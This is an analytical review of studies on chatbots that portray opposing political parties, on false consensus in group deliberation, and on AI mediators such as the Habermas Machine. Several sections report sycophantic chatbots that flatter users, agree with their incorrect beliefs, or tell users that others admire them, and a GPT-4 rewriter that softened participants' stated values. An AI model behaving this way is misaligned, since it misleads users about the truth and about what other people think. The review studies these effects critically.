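### What people learned from the chatbot

In the second study, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated six statements about their own habits and concerns, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible," on a scale from 1 to 5. They also estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. They then talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to answer as a supporter of the other party, and estimated again. The researchers also had each chatbot rate the same statements.

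| | Democrats judging Republicans | Republicans judging Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Other party's own average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Average estimate before the conversation | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Chatbot's answer | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Average miss per person, before | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Average miss per person, after | 1.05 | 0.54 |

Democrats believed that the average Republican rejected these statements, but the average Republican mildly agreed with them. Republicans were much closer to the truth about Democrats. Each chatbot exaggerated its party's position, as other models have done. They put the parties about 1.5 points apart, while the real distance was 0.4. People in both parties still became more accurate after talking to the chatbots.

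The chatbot may not have caused all of the improvement. The study had no control group, so some participants may have improved because they thought about the question a second time or guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The chatbots' own errors are also uncertain. The researchers calculated the chatbots' answers from next-word probabilities, the method that worked worst for GPT-4 in the tests by Meister and colleagues, and a chatbot may come across differently in conversation.

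### When an inaccurate guide helps

A chatbot that is wrong about a group can still improve someone's beliefs about it. Let $b$ be the user's belief, $a$ the AI's portrayal and $t$ the truth. If the user gives the AI a share $w$ of the weight, the new belief is $(1-w)b+wa$, and subtracting the truth gives the new error:

$$\text{new error}=(1-w)(b-t)+w(a-t)$$

The user's new error is a weighted average of their old error and the AI's error. If both estimates are too low, or both too high, the new error lies between the two. The AI then reduces the user's error if its own is smaller and increases it if its own is larger, whatever weight the user gives it.

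If one is too low and the other too high, the errors partly cancel. Suppose the user is too low by $e$ and the AI is too high by $d$. The new error is $-e+w(e+d)$, which is smaller in size than $e$ as long as

$$w<\frac{2e}{e+d}$$

An AI that is further from the truth than the user can therefore still help, provided the user doesn't trust it too much.

The average Democrat's estimate was 1.57 points too low, and the Republican chatbot's was 0.65 points too low. Giving the chatbot any weight improves the Democrat's estimate. Equal weight reduces the error to 1.11 points, and full weight reduces it to 0.65, the lowest any weighting can achieve.

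The average Republican's estimate was 0.19 too low, and the Democratic chatbot's was 0.43 too high. If the Republican gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of $w$ and their own a weight of $1-w$, the new error is $-0.19+0.62w$. The error is zero when $w$ is about 31%, and it is smaller than the original error as long as $w$ is above zero and below about 61%. Relying entirely on the chatbot would produce an error of 0.43, more than twice the original.

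Republicans could also improve because their individual estimates varied a lot. Their average estimate was only 0.19 off because high and low guesses largely canceled out, but individual Republicans missed by 0.70 on average. The chatbot was therefore less accurate than Republicans' average estimate but more accurate than a typical Republican. For example, someone who put Democrats at 3.2 would become more accurate by giving the chatbot any weight.

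If everyone in a party gave the chatbot the same weight, and their estimates followed a bell curve, the improvements in the table would be consistent with Democrats giving it a little over half the weight and Republicans about a quarter. A weight of a quarter would move the average Republican estimate from 3.96 to 4.11, almost exactly the right answer. This rough calculation suggests that Republicans benefited partly because they only partly accepted what the chatbot told them.

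Relying on the chatbot can reduce accuracy most for people who already know the other side well. A Republican who puts Democrats at 4.3 is only 0.15 too high, but giving the chatbot's estimate half the weight moves the Republican's to 4.44 and nearly doubles the error. Anyone who starts with exactly the right answer becomes less accurate by giving this chatbot any weight. An average improvement of 0.16 points among Republicans could easily include people who became less accurate.

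Users can't tell which case they are in because they don't know the truth. Ideally, well-informed users would give the chatbot less weight, but in Payne and colleagues' experiments, people's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood those who disagreed with them.

### Warmer for a few days

Participants in the second study also felt warmer towards the other party after the conversation, by 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Just under half became warmer, and most of the others did not change. Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to warm more, but the correlation was weak (0.22). Republicans warmed by about 3.5 points, but the correlation among them was −0.01, so learning the truth about Democrats' environmental views probably wasn't the reason they warmed.

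In the third study, researchers randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk to a Republican chatbot about environmental policy or, as controls, to debate cats versus dogs with a chatbot or play the video game Space Invaders. Average warmth towards Republicans was 29.2 after the Republican chatbot, 17.0 after the pet debate and 17.1 after the game, so talking to a chatbot made no difference unless it spoke for Republicans.

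This study did not measure warmth beforehand, and after exclusions the Republican-chatbot group was the smallest, with 198 people compared with 244 and 237 in the other two groups. If people who disliked the Republican chatbot were more likely to drop out or break the rules, the effect would look too large. This is less of a concern in light of the fifth study, which measured the warmth of 1,104 Democrats before and after a five-minute conversation. Those who talked to the Republican chatbot ended up 9.75 points warmer than those who talked about cats and dogs.

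For the last two studies, Lira Luttges and colleagues rewrote the chatbot's instructions so that it would acknowledge what was reasonable in the user's view, admit where the party it represented gets things wrong, and mention shared values. Few real partisans do all of this, so users may have warmed to the chatbot's pleasant manner. But the third study found a similar effect with plain instructions, so the pleasant manner wasn't essential.

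The researchers believe that the chatbots worked mainly by giving people information that contradicted their stereotypes. When GPT-5.4-mini rated 4,012 conversations, the party chatbots scored 2.83 out of 5 for contradicting stereotypes, compared with 1.33 for the cats-and-dogs chatbots. The differences in empathy and friendliness were smaller. But the scale gives the lowest score to any chatbot that doesn't represent a group, so most of this gap was built into the comparison. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give some users an accurate chatbot and others an equally friendly but stereotyped one.

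In the fourth study, which measured behavior, 1,069 people spent five minutes talking with either a chatbot that took the opposing side on immigration or the one that discussed cats and dogs. They then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of writing about their own death, and had to do what they chose. Of those who had talked with the opposing chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. The true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. This is better evidence than a rating of warmth, but in daily life people can avoid their opponents without having to do something unpleasant instead.

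Most of the warmth was gone a week later. Among the 924 people who returned from the fifth study, the difference between the groups had shrunk from 9.75 points to 1.03, which is not distinguishable from zero. In another analysis, based on people's rank order, about a fifth of the effect remained. When the researchers added people from the third study, they again detected a small effect, mostly among the more extreme half of participants. That analysis was unplanned, and the planned test showed no clear difference between extreme and moderate partisans.

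### An opponent who agrees with you

In real political conversations, people from the other party usually disagree with you, so it is hard to tell whether a conversation's effects come from the person's party or from the disagreement. With a chatbot, researchers can set party and agreement separately. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,983 Americans, who each picked a political issue and wrote down their opinion. Each then discussed the issue with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with what they had written.

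The table compares three of the groups with people whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them. Perceived distance is how far apart participants thought the two parties' opinions were. Both measures use scales from 0 to 100, and the later figures come from a survey at least a month afterwards.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization, right afterwards | Perceived distance, right afterwards | Affective polarization, later | Perceived distance, later |
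|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.4 |

A chatbot that spoke for the other party and agreed with the participant had the largest immediate effect on both measures. Participants in this group felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, participants became less polarized mainly because they felt 2.3 points less warm towards their own party. A fall in affective polarization therefore doesn't always mean that people like their opponents more.

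The result for the chatbot that disagreed with participants is less certain. It became smaller and unclear when Kim and colleagues looked only at participants who had correctly recognized the chatbot's stance. More than a third of those who talked to the disagreeing chatbot did not think it had mostly disagreed with them, perhaps because it was so polite.

The conversations changed how participants saw the parties, but did not make their own positions on the issue more moderate or more extreme. Their support for political violence and undemocratic practices did not clearly change either, though it was already low.

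Of the 1,983 participants, 1,627 answered the later survey. None of the later figures in the table is distinguishable from zero once the researchers allow for the number of tests they ran. But people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.9 points further from their own view than the comparison group did.

In this experiment, the researchers decided whether the chatbot would agree with the participant, so its replies did not predict what a typical Republican or Democrat would think of the participant's opinion. If a Democrat wrote that the government should ban all private gun ownership, the "Republican" chatbot in the agreeing condition had to support the ban. Participants can therefore feel warmer toward the other party while their beliefs about its members' views become less accurate.

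The error formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a user's position is 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the user believes the other party's average is 35 when it is actually 40. The agreeing chatbot presents the other party as also being at 90. If the user gives that portrayal 20% of the weight, their estimate rises to 46. The user now sees the other party as 11 points closer, which is about the average shift in this group, but the estimate has gone from 5 points too low to 6 points too high. If the other party's true average were 60, the same conversation would have cut the error from 25 points to 14.

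Kim and colleagues did not measure what party members thought of each participant's opinion, so their results can't show which of these cases was more common. The agreeing chatbot in effect projects the user's opinion onto the other party. A commercial chatbot might do something similar without being told to if it tends to tell users what they want to hear. A user who asked it to speak for the other party would then find that party's members surprisingly reasonable, whether or not they are.

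On average, participants rated the opposing party's chatbot below the midpoint of the scale for how accurately it represented its party when it agreed with them. They also rated their own party's chatbot below the midpoint when it disagreed with them, and above it when it agreed. Users seem to judge a portrayal by whether it fits their expectations, so their ratings can't replace a comparison with what the group's members say. Participants were also less satisfied with an opposing chatbot that agreed with them than with one from their own party that agreed, and less willing to have more conversations of that kind.

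### Arguing with a chatbot

An AI can also argue the other side's case while the user defends their own. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 527 Americans on issues such as voting by mail. In the experiment, 469 participants argued with GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote essays alone. The researchers told some participants to argue for their own view and others against it. The chatbot always took the opposite side, so people who had to argue against their own view heard a fluent defense of what they already believed.

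The researchers expected arguing against one's own view to work better, but arguing for it worked better. Among people who argued for their own view with the chatbot, the gap between how they rated those who agreed with them and those who disagreed shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more than among people who argued against their own view. They also moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side's position. Among people who argued against their own view, those who used the chatbot reported 0.53 standard deviations less understanding of the other side than those who wrote an essay alone, but this comparison is imprecise because so few people wrote essays.

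In Gamba and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote in favor of the view opposite their own moved towards it. A chatbot that defends the writer's real opinion may reverse some of that shift. The exercise went better when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win. About 17% of the people asked to argue against their own view did not, which probably makes the exercise look less effective than it is.

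Participants in this experiment who heard opposing arguments changed their positions, unlike those in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, report a similar result from two experiments with 1,035 people. Talking to chatbots that argued against participants' most polarized views made those views less polarized.

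A good argument can persuade someone without teaching them what the other side thinks. GPT-5.1 may have argued for voting by mail with reasons that few supporters would give. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether supporters of each position recognized the chatbot's arguments as their own.

Two weeks later, 350 people returned and did the same kind of task on a new issue. Before they started, the gap between their ratings of people who agreed with them and people who disagreed was back to about its original size. But these ratings were about opponents on the new issue, so they don't show whether any change in feelings toward the first opponents had lasted. People who had argued against their own view with the chatbot scored slightly higher on a general measure of perspective-taking than they had at the end of the first session. This could be a delayed benefit, but the researchers did not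 plan the analysis in advance and had only ten essay writers for comparison.

### Do the people portrayed recognize themselves?

A chatbot's portrayal can please users and still seem wrong to the people it describes. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 316 people from the United States and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua discuss issues such as abortion and genetically modified food with Meta's Llama model. Some chatbots presented the range of views in the participant's own country, some presented the range of views in a different country, and others stubbornly defended one opinion. Participants used their native language and labeled the replies with tags such as "culturally knowledgeable" or "disrespectful."

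Latin American participants were more likely than Americans to label the chatbot culturally unknowledgeable, even when it was supposed to represent their own country. One Brazilian compared its reply to an essay for a national school exam. Latin Americans also called the chatbot disrespectful more often.

Americans who talked to a chatbot presenting another country's views reported more positive emotions, and those who reported more positive emotions tended to show more empathy for other cultures afterwards. Latin Americans did not show this pattern. This is weak evidence that the chatbot increased Americans' empathy, because the effect is indirect and the researchers could not randomly assign people to enjoy the conversation. But it suggests a risk that Americans may enjoy learning about Latin America from a chatbot that Latin Americans consider ignorant, and that researchers who measured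 only Americans' empathy would count this as a success.

The researchers' main explanation is that the model may have had too little training text in Spanish and Portuguese. The model may also have learned about these countries from people who don't live there. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes research in which models told to answer as members of a group tended to give outsiders' views of it instead.

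One remedy is to base the chatbot on what members of the group have said. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) recorded a discussion among Chinese students in Japan and built a chatbot to convey their views. Japanese students then worked on a task together. Some could question the chatbot during the task, while others read the same material in a document. The synthetic contact studies lacked this comparison, since their control groups learned nothing about the other side.

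Most measures improved with both the chatbot and the document, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Anxiety about meeting the other group fell somewhat more with the chatbot, and perspective-taking improved somewhat more, so a larger study might find an advantage for it. The interviews suggest different benefits. Students who used the chatbot thought more about how the Chinese students saw them, while those who read the document responded more to the Chinese students' own experiences and became more interested in meeting them.

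Some students also relied on the chatbot instead of imagining the other side's view themselves. Others found it hard to see the individual people behind the chatbot because it spoke for the Chinese students as a group. The chatbot could instead quote particular students, including some who disagreed with one another.

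## Would AI predictions correct or amplify false consensus in a group discussion?

A conversation with a chatbot changes what one person believes about others. In a meeting, people also hear one another, and they can agree on a sentence without noticing that they mean different things by it. Suppose six members of a bicycle repair cooperative have a $6,000 surplus to divide, and all six agree that "The policy must be fair." Ida, Jonas and Kofi mean that everyone should get $1,000. Lena, Marek and Nora mean that people who worked more should get more, so Lena, who did a quarter of the work, would get $1,500. Nobody notices the difference during the meeting, and they start arguing when the treasurer pays out the money.

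Before the meeting, a member who knows only their own reading of "fair" should expect about two thirds of the others to share it. After hearing everyone endorse the sentence, a member who takes this at face value will think all five others share it, when only two do. The discussion has made the false consensus worse. The table shows what percentage of the other five a member would think disagree with them. The true figure is 60% for everyone.

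| What the member goes by | Others who seem to disagree | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reading alone | 33% | 27 points |
| The others' endorsement of "fair" | 0% | 60 points |
| A model's correct prediction for each person | 60% | 0 points |
| A model's prediction that all six mean equal shares (Ida, Jonas, Kofi) | 0% | 60 points |
| The same prediction (Lena, Marek, Nora) | 100% | 40 points |

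A perspective model that correctly predicts all six readings raises perceived disagreement from 0% to 60% and removes the error. This would count as a failure in a study that treated lower perceived disagreement as success. The members may leave the meeting less happy, but they can now bargain over what they actually disagree about. For example, they could divide half the money equally and half by work, which would give Lena $1,250.

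A drafting tool could have the opposite effect. Suppose a group is evenly split between two readings of "fair", and the tool picks whichever of three sentences has the highest average predicted agreement. It correctly predicts that members will rate their agreement at 90 out of 100 for a sentence that spells out their own reading, 20 for one that spells out the other reading, and 85 for "The policy must be fair." Each specific sentence averages 55, so the tool picks the vague one. This hides the split even though every prediction is accurate, because the tool predicts whether people will accept a sentence, not what they will take it to mean.

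### How a prediction could help

A model's main advantage over the group's members is that its prediction doesn't have to depend on who asks. Ida's guess about the group starts from her own preference for equal shares, and Lena's starts from hers for pay based on work. A model given the same information about all six members can give both women the same answer, which corrects them both if it is right.

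The model can lose this advantage if the person asking states a view first. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of seven model families in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. So Ida should ask what the others mean by "fair" without mentioning what she means by it.

A model can also make predictions for people who stay silent. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* used models to replay online puzzle discussions in which about a fifth of the human participants never posted a message. If Marek and Nora say nothing, the group hears only one of the three people who favor pay by work. A model that has read what Marek and Nora wrote before the meeting could alert the group that they probably disagree with Ida.

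In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues used a model to bring the views of absent people into group discussions. They sorted the answers of more than 12,000 people in a Dutch climate consultation into typical profiles. During a discussion, the model looked for a profile whose views were missing and argued for those views. Sixteen students, in four groups, discussed one climate policy with this model and a second policy with a model that looked for common ground. With the common-ground model, the average opinion in two of the four groups moved further in the direction the group already leaned. Most groups became more moderate when the model raised missing views.

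The study had only four groups and no discussions without AI, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and Xia and colleagues call the results descriptive. They measured changes in the students' own opinions, not in their beliefs about how common each opinion was. When a model is used to argue for a missing view, the group learns that the view exists, but could also come away thinking that many more people hold it than do.

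A model that knows only what members said in the discussion may miss silent disagreement. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested this with simulated groups in which 80% of members privately opposed a policy. After a discussion in which many of them went along with it, the researchers asked the opponents how many others privately opposed it. GPT-4o mini agents estimated 66% on average, and GPT-4o agents estimated 49%. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for this mistake, in which people privately reject something but believe that others accept it. To correct it, a model would need information from outside the discussion, such as private answers collected beforehand.

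Even an unreliable prediction might help if it gets the group to ask a question. Suppose a model predicts each member's reading correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent. In the cooperative, it would miss the split only if it put all six members on the same side. The chance of this is

$$2\times0.7^3\times0.3^3\approx1.9\%$$

so the model would report a split 98% of the time. But if all six members really did mean equal shares, the model would get all six right only $0.7^6\approx12\%$ of the time, and would wrongly report a split in the other 88% of cases. Its report therefore says almost nothing about whether the group is split.

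If Ida sees a prediction that half the members disagree with her, she may believe in a conflict that doesn't exist. If the model instead prompts everyone to say what they would pay each person, a false alarm takes a few minutes and the answers correct the model's mistakes. Even so, a word that is rarely ambiguous would trigger many unnecessary prompts, and members might start to ignore them.

### How a prediction could make things worse

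Without a model, the members make different mistakes. Ida overestimates support for equal shares, and Lena overestimates support for pay by work. If they compare their guesses, they can see that at least one of them is wrong. But if both consult a model that wrongly predicts that everyone favors equal shares, their guesses will match. Lena, Marek and Nora may each conclude that no one else shares their view and keep quiet, which makes the prediction look correct. A second model may not help, since different models tend to make similar mistakes.

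An average would hide the split too, as it did with the humility ratings. On a scale from 0 for equal shares to 10 for pay by work, the cooperative's average is 5. If only Nora favored pay by work, the average would be 1.7, and the report would barely reflect her view.

Models also agreed too much when they replayed the puzzle discussions, even though each agent started from the answer one real participant gave beforehand. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement. When agents running on a DeepSeek model replayed those discussions, they reached full agreement 85.2% of the time in the model's ordinary mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

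When the researcher hid the agents' messages from one another, full agreement in the ordinary mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those agents had mostly converged by reading each other. In the reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, because each agent tended to reach the same answer alone. The task was a puzzle with a correct solution, however, and *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* mentions that agents agreed too little on a subjective task.

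*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found too much agreement among AI agents on policy questions that have no correct answer. The agents had different values to defend but still chose the same option. Using a different model for each set of values greatly reduced the problem. This is more hopeful than the result for estimating group opinion, where mixing models improved accuracy only slightly. But models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the people they represent, so more disagreement isn't necessarily more accurate.

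A simulated meeting can also look realistic without predicting what the real group would do. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, in which citizens answered surveys before and after discussing an issue. It concludes that a realistic-looking debate, a good match with the population's views, and changes of mind that depend on hearing others are separate properties. If the cooperative's treasurer simulated the meeting and six lively agents settled on equal shares, their liveliness would not be evidence that the real members would do the same. None of these simulations tested whether real people who see the artificial agreement come to believe in it.

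The cooperative's members may also not bother to ask what the others think if they feel they already know from a model's predictions. Asking helped couples predict each other's opinions far better than imagining did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that AI that actively affirms users' views has the effect described in the title over time. This gives some reason for concern, but it doesn't show that predictions stop people in a meeting from asking questions.

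### When the assistant agrees with everyone

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them more than it should. If six people in a group each consult such a chatbot in private, all six could end up believing that most of the group agrees with them.

Suppose Ida knows only her own reading of "fair." If she starts with no idea how common it is, the chance that exactly $k$ of the other five share it is

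$$P(k)=\frac{k+1}{21}$$

Adding up the chances for three, four and five gives 15/21, so she should be 71% sure that most of them agree with her. A chatbot then assures her that they do. If she thinks it would write this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, she should become

$$\frac{0.71\times0.8}{0.71\times0.8+0.29\times0.2}\approx91\%$$

sure. But if the chatbot gives everyone the same assurance, its reply is worth nothing, and she should stay at 71%. If all six members trust it, all six will be 91% sure of something that is false for each of them.

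Some chatbots make flattering claims about what other people think. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes conversations in which users had become caught up in delusions, and reports that 3.6% of the chatbots' messages claimed that others admire the user. These were extreme cases, so the figure probably doesn't apply to someone asking about a cooperative's budget.

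*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most direct test of flattery and perceived agreement. In the study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to give a stranger or invest in stocks. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked with an ordinary chatbot or one whose instructions made it more flattering, or went straight to the decision. Afterwards, they estimated what percentage of other participants had chosen above a certain level, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

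In one decision about fairness, participants chose how much of a $3 prize to give the loser of a typing contest. The winner had probably won by doing more work, but there was a 25% chance that a coin flip had decided the result. One participant thought the winner deserved the money and gave the loser $0.50. The ordinary chatbot called this a "clear and internally consistent stance." Another participant leaned towards giving the loser more and gave $1.25. The more flattering chatbot praised this person for considering fairness. If the two had been in the same cooperative, each would have gone into the meeting with a chatbot's endorsement of a different meaning of "fair."

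Even so, the ordinary chatbot did not increase false consensus overall. Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a higher choice estimated that more of the others had chosen high than people who leaned the other way did. The gap was 0.55 standard deviations, and it is the same kind of gap that Ross and colleagues found with the sandwich boards. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, it was 0.07 or 0.11 standard deviations smaller, depending on the analysis, a reduction of about an eighth or a fifth. Although the ordinary chatbot flattered people and 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's own leaning, the rest may have reminded them why someone would choose differently.

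With the more flattering chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot, but people became more confident that their own leaning was right. This widened the difference in confidence between the two sides by 0.12 standard deviations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar effect on confidence in an earlier experiment. Participants read about conflicts in which most people had judged someone to be in the wrong, and then imagined being that person. Those who read a flattering reply felt more in the right than those who read a reply that matched the majority's judgment. Flattery can therefore make people more confident without making them think that more people agree with them.

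Conlon and Schwardmann believe that users learn something from the chatbot and discount its flattery, much as Ida would if she stayed at 71%. People who use AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leaning than others, which fits this explanation. But the chatbots in this experiment were asked to help people decide, not to predict what others thought, and participants never met as a group. The experiment is good evidence that flattering chatbots don't always increase false consensus, but it doesn't test a chatbot that tells each of six colleagues that the others agree with them.

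### Wording that everyone accepts

The best-known AI tool for finding agreement is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The machine combines these predicted rankings like votes and shows the group the winning statements. Members then rank these statements themselves and criticize the top-ranked one, and the machine revises it.

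Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The predicted vote contributed most to these results. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. That is a modest lead, but the AI is also faster than a human mediator, taking seconds rather than minutes.

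The second model is a perspective model, but like the invented drafting tool, it predicts who will like a sentence, not how they will read it. Ranking gives vague wording less of an advantage than averaging does. If each member of the cooperative ranks their side's specific sentence first, "The policy must be fair" second and the other side's specific sentence last, every pairwise vote ties three to three. But if just one person on each side prefers the vague sentence, perhaps to keep the peace, it beats each specific sentence by four votes to two.

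The machine's real statements are longer than a slogan, and the round of criticism lets members ask what a word means. The criticism may also protect minorities. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight than that. However, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains that the researchers identified the minority by whether people had agreed or disagreed with an initial question. If the question is whether the policy must be fair, all six members of the cooperative agree, so this method finds no minority to protect. High endorsement and less division on the question don't show whether people interpret the final statement the same way.

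Critics have mostly objected to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. The machine's namesake, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, did not hold that discussion should be organized to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to optimize and how to combine votes builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes the agreement as a product of repeated drafting, rating and revising. These arguments are about good deliberation and don't establish that participants left with false beliefs about one another. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a prompt could tell the machine to highlight disagreement instead. For the cooperative, it might then write that all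 six want a fair split, but three mean equal shares and three mean pay based on work.

A similar dispute concerns Polis, an online platform that governments and civic groups use to consult large numbers of people. Participants submit short comments and vote on other people's, but can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and lists the comments with the most support across the groups as "consensus comments." Connor (2026) argues in *Computing consensus* that this produces "illusions of consensus." A Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one trial because its members saw no connection in content between the statements they supposedly agreed on.

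In the cooperative, "The policy must be fair" would get all six votes. But if somebody also submitted "Everyone should get the same amount," the vote would split three to three, and Polis would show two groups. The disagreement would stay hidden only if nobody wrote a specific comment, or if the organizers read only the list of consensus comments. Connor studied media coverage and the developers' public statements, and the Dutch association is a single case. Nobody measured whether participants overestimated how much they agreed. Polis doesn't currently use language models, though its developers have experimented with them.

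Participants in an experiment at an American university made their wording vaguer. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, interviewed 90 people about the minimum wage and about hiring American workers before foreign ones. Then 44 students wrote policies on these topics, trying to win as much support as possible. After each draft, GPT-4.1 predicted how much each interviewee would support it. Some students could also click on an interviewee to hear recorded clips of that person's reasons. Others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

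Both groups raised predicted support from about 50% to between 70% and 75%. But the students who heard reasons wrote statements that acknowledged other views more often, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for those who saw only the numbers. They also felt they understood other people better, although nobody tested whether they did. One student who saw only the numbers described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning." Students who heard the reasons were also tempted to be vague, and one concluded that "the less you say, it seems better."

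This is the clearest observed case of predictions leading people to hide a disagreement, though it rests on a few students' accounts. The interviewees may have been harder to please than the model predicted. Its predictions matched their stated positions on the two original proposals 82% of the time, but this doesn't show how well it predicted their reactions to the students' rewritten versions. The comparison also suggests that the cooperative could use a tool that shows Ida why Lena would object to equal shares. Ida might then deal with the objection instead of writing around it.

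AI can also hide a disagreement by changing what people say before others read it. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, studied 465 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote comments on same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote them to be more constructive. The rewritten versions expressed conservative values less and concern for others more. One Indian participant opposed gay marriage, saying it would affect the country's heritage and culture. GPT-4 changed this to a claim that legalizing it "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage."

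Other participants then compared the original comments with the rewritten ones. Those who opposed same-sex marriage or Islam found the originals closer to their own values, while supporters preferred the rewritten versions. In a real discussion, readers would see only one version. If GPT-4 turned Lena's "People who worked more should get more" into "Everyone's work deserves recognition," Ida would have no reason to suspect they disagree. Shahid and colleagues observed the change in the text but did not ask readers how common they thought each view was, so the effect on false consensus remains a plausible guess.

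### AI facilitators in live discussions

In the largest of these studies of live group discussion, AI facilitators changed what groups decided more clearly than how much they agreed. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments at Google DeepMind with 879 people in total. Groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide donations among three charities, and each person then proposed a division. The groups helped decide how to spend a real $7,200, and those that agreed more had more influence. The first experiment compared three models as facilitators. In the second, with 675 people, each group had one discussion without AI, one with a facilitator that summarized, and one with a facilitator that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing too quickly or without giving reasons.

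Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because the median agreement score was already 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. But the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one than without AI. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which made those proposals seem more important or legitimate. They had not designed the study to test for such shifts. In the cooperative, if Marek asked for $2,000 for himself, a neutral summary that listed his request next to equal shares could pull the group towards his figure.

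Participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, and many wrote that it made sure everyone was heard. The transcripts don't support this. The three people in a group took a total of 15 turns on average without AI and 14 with either facilitator, and they shared the turns about as unequally in all three cases. People's sense that everyone has had a say is therefore weak evidence that the silent members have spoken. The small drop in turns is also consistent with the worry that AI displaces conversation between people, but these facilitators did not predict anyone's views, and Parisi and colleagues did not ask participants to guess what the others thought.

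Unlike the members at the cooperative's meeting, each person in the donation task also had to write down how much money each charity should get, so people couldn't agree on a word while meaning different things by it. The cooperative could do the same without AI. If each member wrote down six dollar amounts before the discussion, Ida would see at once that Lena means something different by "fair."

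## How could the effect on disagreement and polarization be tested?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's predictions help group members judge one another more accurately. Such a test has to measure the accuracy of the predictions separately from how people use them. The following two-stage design is an untested proposal. In stage one, people and a model would predict how the same individuals read the same texts. In stage two, researchers would give discussion groups different kinds of information about their members and measure what changes.

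Stage two would be hard to interpret alone, because if the predictions had no effect, it would be unclear whether the model was inaccurate or the members ignored it. A model that predicts less accurately than people in stage one should still be tested in stage two. People may consult such models even if they are less accurate, and a mediocre prediction could help a group if it gets the members to ask questions.

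### Stage one: an accuracy contest

The targets would be about 200 people who had not contributed to the model's training data, so the model couldn't recognize them. Each would answer 25 calibration questions like those of Epstein and colleagues, then rate the values in 40 new texts.

Another sample would rate the texts in advance, so that the researchers could choose 20 that people mostly read alike and 20 that they disagree about. If all the texts were divisive, anyone who always expected disagreement would score well. Targets would also rate ten of the texts again two weeks later, since their own inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be.

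| What the predictor knows | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education and party | Guess unaided, or after an instruction to imagine the target's point of view | Gets the same facts |
| The same facts and the 25 calibration answers | Read the answers before guessing | Gets the same answers |
| The same facts and a five-minute conversation | Talk with the target | Gets the transcript |
| The facts, the calibration answers and the model's prediction | Guess, see the prediction, then revise | |

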